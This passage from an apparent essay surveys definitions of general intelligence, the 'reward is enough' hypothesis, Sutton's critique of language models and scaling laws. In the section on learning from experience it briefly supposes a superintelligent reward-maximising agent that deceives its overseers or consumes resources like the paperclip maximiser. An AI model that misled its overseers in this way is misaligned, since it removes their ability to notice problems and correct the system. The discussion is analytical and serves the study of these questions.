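This makes one version of the common claim true by definition. If intelligence is the value achieved across all environments, a system that maximises that value is as intelligent as possible. But V is the examiner's measure of the agent, and the agent need not contain any value estimates. We also can't tell from the definition whether a particular training method produces an agent with a high score.

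Deep Blue plays chess superbly but scores very low, because chess is a single, fairly complex environment with a tiny weight, and Deep Blue fails in every other environment. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after which observations, because that program learns a little in almost all of them.

Hutter had already described the agent with the highest possible score, which he called AIXI. It starts with every computable environment as a hypothesis and gives simpler ones more weight. After each observation, it discards or downgrades the hypotheses that fit badly. It works through every possible sequence of future actions and observations, averages the rewards over the remaining hypotheses, and takes the action with the highest expected total. AIXI uses only prediction and search, with no neural network and no parameters adjusted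 by gradient descent. *Machine Super Intelligence* (Legg, 2008) reports a proof that universal agents of this kind converge to optimal behaviour wherever a general agent can.

Nobody can build AIXI or compute Υ exactly. Finding the shortest program for an environment requires ruling out all the shorter ones, but some of those run forever, and no general method can tell which. Even if K were known, AIXI would have to examine an astronomical number of futures. Legg and Hutter suggested estimating an agent's score by testing it on randomly generated environments, and Legg and Veness developed an approximation in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011).

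The weighting is a deeper problem, because the length of a program depends on the programming language. Switching languages changes every K by at most a fixed number of bits, but a change of 100 bits can change a weight by a factor of about 10³⁰. In 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter proved that for any computable agent, some choice of language brings its score as close as we like to the maximum. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports measuring decisions across many environments but rejects the preference for simple ones as a basis for the definition. Most of what people care about, such as running a hospital, probably takes a very long program to describe, so under that preference it would hardly affect the score.

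### Learning new skills efficiently

François Chollet, who designed the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmarks, argues that skill is the wrong measure of intelligence because developers can produce it at any known task with enough built-in knowledge or training data. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) gives the example of a table that stores past situations and looks up the nearest match. With unlimited data, it could master any video game while barely generalising. OpenAI's system for the game Dota 2 trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top players, but amateurs found ways to beat it reliably within days of its public release.

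Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills. Leaving out some averaging, each task contributes

value of the skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

Priors are the share of the solution already in the system at the start, and experience is the relevant new information it receives in training. Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that can't be derived from the starting system and the simplest program that does best in training. In CoinRun, that program runs right and dodges obstacles. If the test levels put the coin in random places, a solution also has to find the coin, so generalisation difficulty is well above zero.

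Suppose two systems reach the same skill, valued at 1, on a task of difficulty 0.5. Both start with priors of 0.2, but one needs experience of 0.3 and the other 0.8. The first scores 0.5/0.5 = 1 and the second 0.5/1 = 0.5. If the difficulty is zero, the score is zero however well the system performs.

The two definitions conflict when applied to an enormous table that lists a good action for every situation in a vast number of environments. Legg and Hutter's definition would give the table a high score because it measures only performance, while Chollet's would give it roughly zero because the table had the answers from the start. Legg and Hutter also want a single scale for all possible agents, while Chollet thinks a measure makes sense only for a chosen range of tasks, and he chooses tasks that matter to humans.

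Chollet's formula also uses Kolmogorov complexity, so it can't be computed either. In practice, researchers test a system on puzzles that are meant to be new to it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that a benchmark of such puzzles may measure aptitude for one kind of puzzle instead of general intelligence.

To apply the definition to a language model, we must also choose what counts as the system. Chollet separates the "intelligent system", which learns, from the "skill program" that it produces. Normally, the training procedure is the intelligent system and a trained network with fixed parameters is the skill program. But a language model can learn new tasks from its context, so we could also treat the trained model as the system and everything it gained from pretraining as its priors. The training procedure looks inefficient because it needs trillions of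 tokens, but the trained model could look very efficient if it actually learns a task from a few examples and pretraining gave it little relevant knowledge.

### Matching a person

Other definitions use people as the standard. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires an AI to match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It gives an AI up to 10 points for each of ten broad abilities, taken from a leading psychological theory of human intelligence.

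| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

These scores are old for this field, and the definition's website still had none for newer models in August 2026, but the profile is still useful. GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics, so a model that solved a famous open problem would not score any higher there. The zero is for tasks like recalling today what a user said yesterday. Hendrycks and colleagues regard very long context windows and searchable databases as workarounds that hide this weakness.

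The total depends on how we combine the abilities. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to a plain average because it lets strengths make up for a missing ability. If we instead multiplied the ten scores and took the tenth root, GPT-5's zero for storing memories would make its total zero, and a single point there would raise it to about 49 per cent. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that a total can mislead, and recommend reporting the whole profile.

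Google DeepMind's definition compares systems with people who are skilled at each task. As Todd explains in *Do we already have AGI?*, "competent AGI" has to beat half of them at a wide range of non-physical tasks, and "expert AGI" has to beat 90 per cent. The 2025 version of DeepMind's paper rated existing systems as "emerging", one level below "competent". In October 2026, DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, still said AGI was two to three years away. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* lists continual learning and memory among the gaps he identified in April that year.

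Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at the University of California San Diego argued in a February 2026 comment in *Nature* that language models already qualify as generally intelligent. According to Johnson's article for the university, they require breadth across several fields and competence within them, but not perfection, a body or a human way of thinking. They set out three levels of evidence: holding an adequate conversation, performing like an expert in several fields, and making revolutionary discoveries. They say that the best models meet the first two, and that few people meet the third.

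The models trained on Manhattan routes shared a training objective but learned very different maps. Knowing that a language model is trained to predict tokens doesn't tell us how it works, so that alone can't show that language models and people aren't comparable.

Chen and colleagues disagree with Hendrycks and colleagues mainly about memory. They regard instant learning as more than we require of individual people. A person who can't form new memories after a brain injury may still reason and talk well, and most of us would hesitate to say they have no general intelligence. However, such a person can't do most jobs without help. If we use "general intelligence" to describe what a system could do in place of a person, the stricter definition is more useful.

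### Whether any intelligence is general

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, rejects the concept of general intelligence. He argues that humans seem general only because we can't imagine the problems we are unable to solve (Fast Company, 2025). Hassabis publicly disagreed, and LeCun replied that the brain can represent only a vanishingly small share of all possible functions, according to a report on Webull.

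The arithmetic supports LeCun, but his argument sets a standard that nothing can meet. There are 2^(2¹⁰⁰) functions that assign yes or no to every string of 100 bits. A brain that stored 10¹⁵ bits could be in at most 2^(10¹⁵) states, a negligible fraction of that number, and the same is true of any machine that could ever exist. Almost all of those functions are also patternless, which is why Goldblum and colleagues rejected a similar use of the no-free-lunch theorems.

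Chollet agrees that human intelligence is specialised, and gives better evidence. People are good at finding a short route through a set of points on a page, but do worse than a very simple program when asked for the longest route. Chollet concludes that generality is a matter of degree. LeCun called the dispute with Hassabis largely semantic, since he objects to using "general" to mean "human-level". *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, proposes a different goal of building systems that can learn to exceed humans at anything important we do, and can also fill in skills we lack. This goal is more demanding than most definitions of AGI.

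### Three test cases

| Definition | AlphaZero after training on chess | A language model | A rat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | Close to zero | Unknown, probably much higher | Unknown, probably above AlphaZero |
| Chollet | A skill, not an intelligence | Depends on how it learns unfamiliar tasks | High on a rat's problems, low on ours |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | About 0 per cent | 57 per cent (GPT-5) | About 0 per cent |
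| Chen and colleagues | Not general | General | Not general |
| LeCun | Specialised | Specialised | Specialised |

The AlphaZero column would look better if we judged the training procedure instead of the finished player. The same procedure mastered three games, and in 2022 DeepMind adapted it to find faster ways to multiply matrices. Each new problem still required a new network and a vast amount of practice, so the procedure would do poorly on Chollet's measure.

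The rat is the hardest case. It can't read or do arithmetic, but it can learn which lever brings food and remember the answer the next day. Simple environments like this one have the most weight in Legg and Hutter's sum. The rat would fail tests that depend on language, but it has the lasting memory on which GPT-5 scored zero. People who call language models less intelligent than a rat usually have learning from experience in mind, while those who disagree are thinking of knowledge and reasoning.

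### Three meanings of "paradigm"

People who doubt that present AI will become general often say that it needs a new paradigm. The word can refer to at least three things:

- **A problem statement**, such as "maximise reward". This specifies what a system should achieve but not how. AIXI, a Q-learning table and AlphaZero are all answers to it, and the "reward is enough" hypothesis is a claim about this sense.
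- **A learning method**, usually gradient descent on large neural networks. Deep Learning with Python, which Chollet co-wrote, uses the word this way when it calls curve fitting "the paradigm of deep learning". The book's claim that language models are helpless with new puzzles predates Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3.
- **A product recipe**, currently a transformer that developers pretrain on text and other data and then improve with reinforcement learning.

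LeCun does not reject deep learning, but he told an audience at Davos in January 2026 that training language models, or training on text alone, will never produce human-level intelligence (Fortune, 2026). His new company plans to train world models on video, having them predict abstract features instead of individual pixels. If the company succeeded using neural networks and gradient descent, that would refute the view that language models are enough and support the view that deep learning is enough.

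Training methods have already changed since 2022, when chatbots relied on pretraining and human feedback. Later models also learned to reason at length before answering. Someone who said in 2022 that pretraining alone would not be enough could call this a new paradigm, while an opponent could call it an extension of the old one.

### How recent a common ancestor?

Scott Alexander offers a more precise way to ask the question in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a May 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten. He arranges the main discoveries as an evolutionary tree: neural networks in the 1950s, multi-layer networks in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022, and long reasoning in 2024. He asks how recent the last common ancestor of general AI and today's language models will be. If LeCun is right, they will share deep learning but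 not the transformer. Alexander thinks general AI will very likely use neural networks, because the brain is one.

He estimates the wait for the next big discovery with Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it has lasted so far. If a period has lasted a years, a simple version of the rule gives

probability that it lasts at least t more years = a / (a + t)

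The transformer was nine years old in 2026, so an equally important advance has a 50 per cent chance of arriving within nine years and a 25 per cent chance of arriving within three. Deep learning was 16 years old, so an advance as important as that has a 50 per cent chance of arriving within 16 years and a 25 per cent chance within about five. Alexander concludes that even people who think a new paradigm is necessary shouldn't assume that general AI is far away. He adds that a new method could spread faster than the transformer did, because companies already have the computing power to scale it up.

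This is a good reply to the argument that general AI must be decades away because it needs a new paradigm. The numbers are much less well supported than the conclusion, since each rests on a single interval and on milestones chosen in hindsight. If the common ancestor were the multi-layer network of 1967, the same formula would give 59 years for an even chance and about 20 for a 25 per cent chance. Alexander expects the growing number of researchers to roughly offset the increasing difficulty of discoveries, but that is a guess about a field with few precedents. The formula also estimates the wait for some discovery as important as the transformer, which may not be the one that general AI needs.

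## Whether maximising reward is enough for intelligence

Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough*, argue that "maximise reward" may be the only problem statement general intelligence needs. Sutton co-wrote the paper, which came out of DeepMind. A footnote in it separates two claims that are easy to confuse:

- **The reward hypothesis**, which Sutton had stated in 2004, is that every goal can be expressed as maximising the expected sum of a single number received over time.
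- **The reward-is-enough hypothesis** is that the abilities we associate with intelligence would arise in the service of maximising one such reward, and that many different rewards would do.

Maximising reward might produce intelligence even if some goals can't be written as rewards, because maximising reward for the others might be enough. And if every goal can be written as a reward, we still don't know what abilities an agent would acquire by pursuing one of them.

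### Goals that no reward can express

In the slide deck *The Increasing Role of Sensorimotor Experience in AI*, Sutton admits that, to many people, a single number seems too small to represent goals like raising a family or saving the planet.

*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) points out that the reward hypothesis is trivially true if the goal is to follow one particular policy, because every policy is optimal for some reward. But most goals are looser than that. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) considers three kinds of task, in which a designer names a set of acceptable policies, ranks policies, or ranks whole sequences of states and actions. For each kind, it proves that some tasks cannot be captured by any Markov reward, meaning a reward that depends only on the current step.

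Their clearest example has two states and two actions. Suppose a cleaning robot alternates between a kitchen and a hall whatever it does, and in each room it can vacuum or mop. The owner wants it to vacuum one room and mop the other, and doesn't mind which. Write K for the rewards in the kitchen and H for those in the hall:

| Policy | Reward per round | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuum kitchen, mop hall | K(vacuum) + H(mop) | Yes |
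| Mop kitchen, vacuum hall | K(mop) + H(vacuum) | Yes |
| Vacuum both | K(vacuum) + H(vacuum) | No |
| Mop both | K(mop) + H(mop) | No |

The two acceptable rows add up to the same total as the two unacceptable ones, whatever numbers the owner chooses, so the acceptable policies can't both earn more than the unacceptable ones. Discounting doesn't help, because it only multiplies each room's rewards by a fixed weight. Rewards also can't express the task of always moving in the same direction across a grid, with any direction allowed, when the state records only the agent's position.

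Abel and colleagues also drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward, and this became more common as the acceptable policies differed more from one another. Random sets may not resemble anything people want, but the failures are not confined to a few contrived cases. Abel and colleagues also give an efficient procedure that finds a suitable reward whenever one exists. They prove that a task can be expressible in each of several environments without any single reward working in all of them, which matters for an agent meant to be general.

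### Letting the state include the past

The cleaning example is easy to repair. If the state also records which tool the robot used last, the owner can give 1 point whenever it switches tools. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out exactly when such repairs are necessary. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories (sequences of observations and actions) and between gambles over histories. A Markov reward can express the goal if and only if the preferences meet five conditions:

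1. Completeness: for any two options, the goal ranks one above the other or treats them as equally good.
2. Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
3. Independence: if A is better than B, then a coin toss between A and C is better than a coin toss between B and C, and the same holds for biased coins.
4. Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
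5. Temporal indifference: putting the same step before two histories multiplies the difference in their value by a factor between 0 and 1, which may depend on the step.

Under these conditions, the value u of a history satisfies an equation much like Bellman's:

u(step, then the rest) = reward for the step + γ(step) · u(the rest)

The cleaning task fails the fifth condition. After the robot has vacuumed the kitchen, mopping the hall is better than vacuuming it, but after the robot has mopped the kitchen, vacuuming the hall is better. The condition rules out this reversal because multiplying a difference by a positive factor can't change its sign.

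If we drop the fifth condition and keep the other four, a reward still exists, but it depends on the whole history. Each step's reward is the value of the history after the step minus its value before, so the rewards add up to the value of the complete history. This removes the cleaning and grid counterexamples. But if each step has ten possible combinations of observation and action, there are 10¹⁰⁰ histories of 100 steps, and an agent will almost never see the same one twice. The agent, or whoever computes the reward, may also need to remember the entire past. Abel and colleagues set such rewards aside partly because they doubted that an agent could learn from them.

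Including the full history in the state is less of a drawback for language models than it seems, because their state is already the whole text so far. A checker that scores a finished answer therefore rewards a complete history. The network can handle the large number of possible histories because it treats similar texts similarly. Counterexamples that rely on a state that omits part of the history therefore don't limit this kind of training much.

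Violations of the other four conditions are harder to repair. A person may find justice and mercy impossible to compare, which is different from finding them equally good, and *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) stresses that a reward can't encode a goal with such gaps. Hard limits can violate independence. Suppose a robot should collect as much rubbish as possible while using at most 5 units of energy on average. Plan A collects 4 pieces with 5 units, and plan B collects 10 with 8 units, so A is better because B breaks the limit. If the robot instead tosses a coin and stays at home on tails, plan A averages 2 pieces and 2.5 units, and plan B averages 5 pieces and 4 units. Both are now within the limit, so B is better.

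Risk aversion causes a similar problem. Suppose a coin gives an agent 0 or 1 points, and the agent then chooses another 0 or 1. Always choosing 1 gives an average total of 1.5 with a variance of 0.25, while choosing the opposite of the coin always gives exactly 1. If the agent scores a policy by its average total minus 4 times the variance, the second policy is better, but the agent has to remember the coin to follow it. A richer state, which Bowling and colleagues say solves this problem, allows a reward that makes the right policy optimal, but no reward can reproduce all of the agent's preferences. An even gamble between totals of 0 and 1 scores 0.5 − 4 × 0.25 = −0.5, which is less than a certain 0. An expected reward can't rank them this way, because an average can't be lower than the worst outcome. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives exact conditions under which a Markov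 reward can express risk-sensitive goals, goals with several objectives, and goals about what the agent remains able to do.

### Several objectives at once

In *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), Vamplew, Smith and colleagues argue that intelligent agents need a separate reward for each objective. Silver and colleagues had written that one number can represent a weighted combination of objectives, but Vamplew and colleagues reply that weighted sums can't select every sensible compromise. Suppose a self-driving taxi has three policies. The first scores 9 for speed and 1 for safety, the second scores 1 for speed and 9 for safety, and the third scores 4 for both. Whatever the weights, the third policy's weighted average is 4 and at least one of the others averages 5 or more. So maximising the weighted average never selects the third policy, even if the taxi's owner wants the lower of the two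 scores to be as high as possible.

A single number can still express this preference if it isn't a weighted sum of the two scores. The owner could wait until the end of each trip and give a reward equal to the lower score, which is 4 for the balanced policy and 1 for the others. The taxi's state would have to keep track of both scores during the trip. A strict priority, such as "safety first, and speed only to break ties", is harder to express. It violates continuity, because no amount of time saved can make up for even the smallest extra chance of a crash. But with only finitely many policies to rank, a large enough weight on safety gives the same order.

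Vamplew and colleagues also argue against a single reward from biology. Evolution selects for reproduction alone, but the animals it produces have many separate drives, including hunger, thirst and avoidance of pain. One region of the brain may convert these to a common scale, but their weights change, since food is worth more to a hungry animal. That doesn't rule out a single reward, because the state can include hunger. Their practical argument is stronger. An agent that has learned separate values for speed and safety can change its behaviour as soon as its owner's priorities change, while one trained only on the combined score has to learn again.

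So the reward hypothesis is false if it means that a Markov reward can express every goal. It is true for goals that meet Bowling and colleagues' conditions, and many practical goals come close enough to meeting them. These limits barely weaken the second hypothesis, which requires only that some suitable rewards exist.

### How reward might produce intelligence

Silver and colleagues' argument has roughly five steps:

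1. Intelligence is a flexible ability to achieve goals, and rewards can represent a wide variety of goals.
2. In an environment as complex as the natural world, earning a lot of reward requires many abilities, even if the reward is simple.
3. An agent that maximises reward there must therefore have those abilities.
4. The most general way to maximise reward is to learn how by trial and error.
5. So a powerful enough learning agent in a rich enough environment would become generally intelligent.

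They present the last step as a conjecture. Their main example for the second and third is a squirrel that acts to minimise hunger. It needs perception to identify good nuts, motor control to collect them, planning to decide where to store them, and memory to find them again. It also needs some social intelligence to mislead other squirrels about where the nuts are. A separate goal for each ability would explain what the squirrel can do, but the single goal also explains why it needs these abilities and how they fit together.

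"Reward is Enough" uses AlphaZero as its example from AI. Earlier research on Go had split the game into openings, shape, tactics and endgames, each with its own objective, and programmers struggled to combine the parts. AlphaZero's only reward was the result of the game, and it learned all these skills together. The same procedure produced different skills in chess, such as keeping the king safe.

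Silver and colleagues claim that the choice of reward matters little. They imagine an agent that gets +1 for each round pebble it collects. To keep increasing its total, it might have to understand tides, use vehicles, persuade people to help, or found a company. They mean this to be a much stronger claim than the trivial one that designers can reward any behaviour they want. Still, it can't hold for every reward. An agent rewarded for staying still could get a perfect score by doing nothing, whereas there are always more pebbles to collect.

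The second step is weaker than the examples suggest. Squirrels need memory and planning, but grass and bacteria have reproduced in the same natural world for far longer without either. Intelligence helps with some ways of earning reward in a rich environment, but other ways may not require any. Which way a learner finds depends on where it starts and what it can easily change.

### Whether an agent could learn to do it

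Even if a perfect reward maximiser would be intelligent, it may be impossible to train one. The combination lock was hard for an agent acting at random, although the best policy was simple. A pebble collector that has to found a company before its income rises needs a far longer sequence of correct actions.

Silver and colleagues concede much of this. They offer no guarantee about how much experience an agent would need, and they accept that learning fails in some artificial environments. They answer the worry that a single number carries too little information by saying that the agent can also learn from everything else it observes. It can learn a value function, build a model that predicts its observations, or watch how other agents behave. This is a reasonable answer, but it changes what "enough" means, because reward defines success while most of the information the agent learns from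 comes from elsewhere.

The psychologist Herbert Roitblat objects in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* that the argument is circular. If intelligence means achieving goals, and reward measures how well an agent achieves them, then explaining intelligence by reward is like saying that opium causes sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. This is a fair criticism of the argument's first step, which is close to a definition. But the claim that an agent rewarded for collecting pebbles would learn to use language could turn out to be false. The argument's main weakness is that most of its evidence consists of plausible stories about why existing abilities are useful.

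Roitblat also argues that reward only selects among possibilities that something else has to supply. For example, a mouse in a cave doesn't learn to fly and navigate by sonar, however much it would benefit. The possibilities come from genes in animals and from designers in AI. AlphaZero's designers built in so much that it didn't have to learn that it was playing a game.

Silver and colleagues answer that natural selection is itself a kind of reward maximisation, with reproductive success as the score. It produced the newborn brain, which then learns by trial and error. They also accept that some knowledge has to be innate, since a newborn gazelle can't learn from experience to run from a lion. Evolution shows that selection by a single score can eventually produce general intelligence. But it took billions of years and vast numbers of organisms, so we can infer little from it about whether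 one agent could become generally intelligent within an affordable training run.

The abilities an agent learns also depend on its environment. AlphaZero plays Go better than any person, but nothing in Go requires it to speak or recognise a face. Silver and colleagues reply that different environments would lead to different forms of intelligence, and that no particular detail of the environment is essential, just as children develop sophisticated abilities in every culture. But the environment must still be rich. Slides for a course at McGill University, also called *Reward is Enough*, suggest that "Interaction + Goals are enough" might be a better title, and say that most environments in reinforcement learning research are definitely not rich enough.

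### Learning from experience

In April 2025 Silver and Sutton turned the hypothesis into a research programme in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They argue that imitating people can't by itself lead to superhuman ability in most important fields, because new theorems and technologies are by definition missing from human data. They want agents to learn over months or years in one continuous stream instead of in separate conversations. These agents would act through computers, sensors and laboratory equipment, and plan with a learned model of what their actions cause.

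The programme also changes where reward comes from. When an expert rates a cake recipe by reading it, the agent can't discover a recipe that is better than the expert realises. A "grounded" reward would instead come from people who have eaten the cake. Other grounded rewards include exam results, heart rates and measurements of a new material's strength.

Their main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It began with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated 100 million more by interacting with a proof checker. This shows how far experience can go beyond human data. But AlphaProof started from human proofs, and it got quick and certain feedback from the proof checker, which a system giving health advice over a year would not get.

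Silver and Sutton now say that pursuing one fixed reward doesn't seem to suit a general-purpose assistant that has to do what its users want. They propose a neural network that chooses the reward. If a user asks to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps, then adjust the combination according to the user's satisfaction. They keep the 2021 hypothesis in a footnote, and add that the user's feedback can be treated as the single reward underlying all the others.

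This proposal also addresses a safety objection. Vamplew and colleagues compared the pebble collector to the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that uses up the world's resources to make paperclips. Silver and Sutton reply that an adjustable reward could respond to signs of human concern long before that point, though they admit this guarantees nothing. The correction works only if people notice the problem in time and the agent doesn't mislead them. Vamplew and colleagues acknowledge that a superintelligent system might also deceive its overseers under their own proposal.

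Value learning is also least reliable on long streams, because errors build up. Silver and Sutton say that researchers still need to develop, among other things, better methods for estimating values from unfinished streams.

### Sutton's case against language models

Sutton thinks that language models are the wrong place to start. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Richard Sutton*, from September 2025, he made several separate criticisms:

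- Language models learn what a person would say in a situation, whereas a model of the world predicts what will happen.
- They have no real goal, because predicting the next token doesn't change anything in the world.
- Nothing in a conversation tells them whether they said the right thing. Without a definition of "right", what they learned from text can't count as a first approximation to the truth.
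- An unexpected reply doesn't cause any lasting change in them.
- Methods built on human knowledge have repeatedly lost to methods that improve with more computing power, a pattern that Sutton named "the bitter lesson" in 2019.

The first criticism is too sweeping. Much text records what happened, so predicting the next line of a laboratory report or an error log partly means predicting the world. Transformers trained only on sequences of moves have also learned to track the state of an Othello board or a taxi's position in Manhattan.

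The points about goals and truth apply to pretraining but not to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a checker defines the right answer. When Patel mentioned the models that won gold at the Mathematical Olympiad, Sutton conceded that a system can have the goal of finding a proof. He considers mathematics a special case because it is more like planning, whereas an agent must learn the consequences of its actions in the physical world from experience. Programming seems to be in between, since an agent can run its code and see what happens.

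Patel's main reply was that imitation gives a model a good starting point for learning from experience, because the model then gets some answers right and training can build on those. The parity experiments support him, because in them reinforcement learning built on worked examples in the training text. Later, on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel compared human data to fossil fuels, which are not renewable but did not lead civilisation to a dead end.

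Sutton agreed in the interview that starting from human knowledge doesn't have to be a mistake, but he claimed that it has always turned out badly in practice, perhaps because researchers become attached to their approach. Go fits this pattern, since AlphaGo learned partly from human games and AlphaZero surpassed it without them. But unlimited practice like AlphaZero's isn't possible for most real tasks.

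Sutton and Patel also disagreed about how people learn. Sutton said that infants learn by trying things and that imitation adds only a little, so if we understood a squirrel, we would understand most of human intelligence. Patel replied that Arctic seal hunting involves so many steps that nobody could work it out alone, so each generation has to copy its elders. Sutton accepted the example but still considered imitation a small addition to trial and error. But imitation may matter most if the aim is to explain what people can do that squirrels can't.

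His most durable criticism is that deployed models don't keep learning. In 2026 he founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed to build agents that do. In the Sequoia Capital podcast interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they defend the "big world hypothesis", which holds that the world is vastly more complex than any agent. An agent's knowledge is therefore a rough approximation that it has to keep adjusting to the part of the world it is in. They reject artificial training data and hand-built simulators for the same reason. When the interviewer pointed out that some self-driving car companies train mostly in simulation, Javed replied that engineers have to keep correcting the simulator, and that an agent should learn and correct its own. According to the podcast's summary, Sutton now says that language models represent about a quarter of intelligence, a milder view than the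 Patel interview's subtitle, which describes them as a dead end.

### Ineffable Intelligence

Silver left DeepMind to test these ideas at his own London company, Ineffable Intelligence. He wants it to build an "endlessly learning superintelligence", according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*. Like Patel, he compares human data to fossil fuel, but he draws the opposite conclusion. Folha de Pernambuco's *Quem é David Silver, cientista por trás de nova aposta bilionária* quotes him describing systems that learn for themselves as the renewable alternative, which can keep learning without limit.

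By April 2026 the company had raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5.1 billion without an established product (Exame, *Quem é David Silver, cientista por trás da startup bilionária de IA*, 2026). It plans to build a "superlearner" that discovers general knowledge without large collections of human data. In June it chose Google Cloud to supply its computing power, using Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips (Stanciuc, *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*, 2026). *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company added the six in September and intends to use the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing systems.

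Silver and Sutton themselves write that the generation of agents built with those methods never progressed from simulations with precise rewards to open-ended problems in the real world. Ineffable would need an environment rich enough to require general abilities and fast enough to allow billions of attempts. If it succeeded, its system would be much better evidence for the reward-is-enough hypothesis than any language model, because a system that had never seen human text couldn't have got its abilities by imitating people.

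## Whether performance keeps rising with scale

Unlike Ineffable, most large AI companies are betting on making present systems bigger. According to *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, by Satariano, Mozur and colleagues, the hundreds of large data centres now under construction reflect a belief that with more data and computing power, AI will take over more human work and solve harder problems. The argument that this leads to general intelligence has two premises: that performance will keep rising with scale, and that high enough performance amounts to general intelligence. Support for the first premise comes mainly from scaling laws, formulas that researchers fit to the results of training runs of different sizes.

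### The law for pretraining

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that a language model's loss falls smoothly as developers increase its size, its training data and the computing power they spend on it. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and fitted a formula that became the standard one:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The first term is the loss that would remain even with an unlimited model and unlimited data, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from limited data.

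| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Size term | Data term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| Hypothetical | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.81 |

Gopher and Chinchilla are DeepMind models that took about the same computing power to train. Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers to spend most of any increase in computing power on larger models, and Gopher fits that advice. Chinchilla is a quarter of the size but was trained on almost five times as much text, so the formula predicts a lower loss for it, and it also performed better in practice. The computing power needed for training is roughly proportional to N × D, so the hypothetical model would need 100 times as much as Chinchilla. This increase would roughly halve the part of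 the loss above the floor, from 0.25 to 0.12.

The floor is uncertain. Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the formula in 2024, using data they recovered from one of the original graphs, and got 1.82 instead of 1.69.

Developers no longer follow either law when they choose a model's size and training data. The laws show how to minimise the loss for a given training budget, but small models are cheaper to run, so developers train them on far more text than the 2022 formula recommends. In 2024 Meta trained the smallest Llama 3 model on almost 1,900 tokens per parameter, compared with 20 for Chinchilla.

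The formula also predicts only the loss on text like the training data. A loss of 1.94 means that the model typically gives the actual next token a probability of about 14 per cent, and 1.81 means about 16 per cent. The difference makes a 20-token sentence about 12 times more probable, but we can't tell from either loss whether the model can write a proof. A small improvement in prediction can produce a large improvement in an ability. If a task has ten steps that must all be right, raising the success rate per step from 80 to 90 to 95 per cent raises the success rate on the whole task from 11 to 35 to 60 per cent. A model can also have a low loss and still fail, like the parity model that saw too few worked examples.

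Developers now scale reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, and it has its own scaling laws. The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into one index. Since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, the top score on this index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. The faster progress roughly coincides with heavier use of reinforcement learning.

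### A curve that levels off

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, trained models on mathematics problems and measured the pass rate, the share of answers that were right, on 1,000 problems they had held back. The whole study took more than 400,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour). They found that the pass rate R follows an S-shaped curve:

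R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

C is the computing power spent on reinforcement learning, and R₀ is the pass rate at the start. A is the ceiling, C_mid is the amount of computing power that achieves half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. For illustration, take a starting rate of 21 per cent, a ceiling of 61 per cent, a midpoint of 10,000 GPU-hours and B = 1:

| GPU-hours | Pass rate |
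|---|---|
| 1,000 | 25% |
| 10,000 | 41% |
| 100,000 | 57% |
| 1,000,000 | 61% |

The first two tenfold increases each add 16 points, and the third adds about 3.

The best recipe in the study had an estimated ceiling of 61 per cent. Khatri and colleagues fitted a curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of its run, and the curve correctly predicted the results up to 100,000. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can be predictable, but doubling the computing power is only a weak test of whether the estimated ceiling is right. The problems held back for testing also came from the same collection as the training problems.

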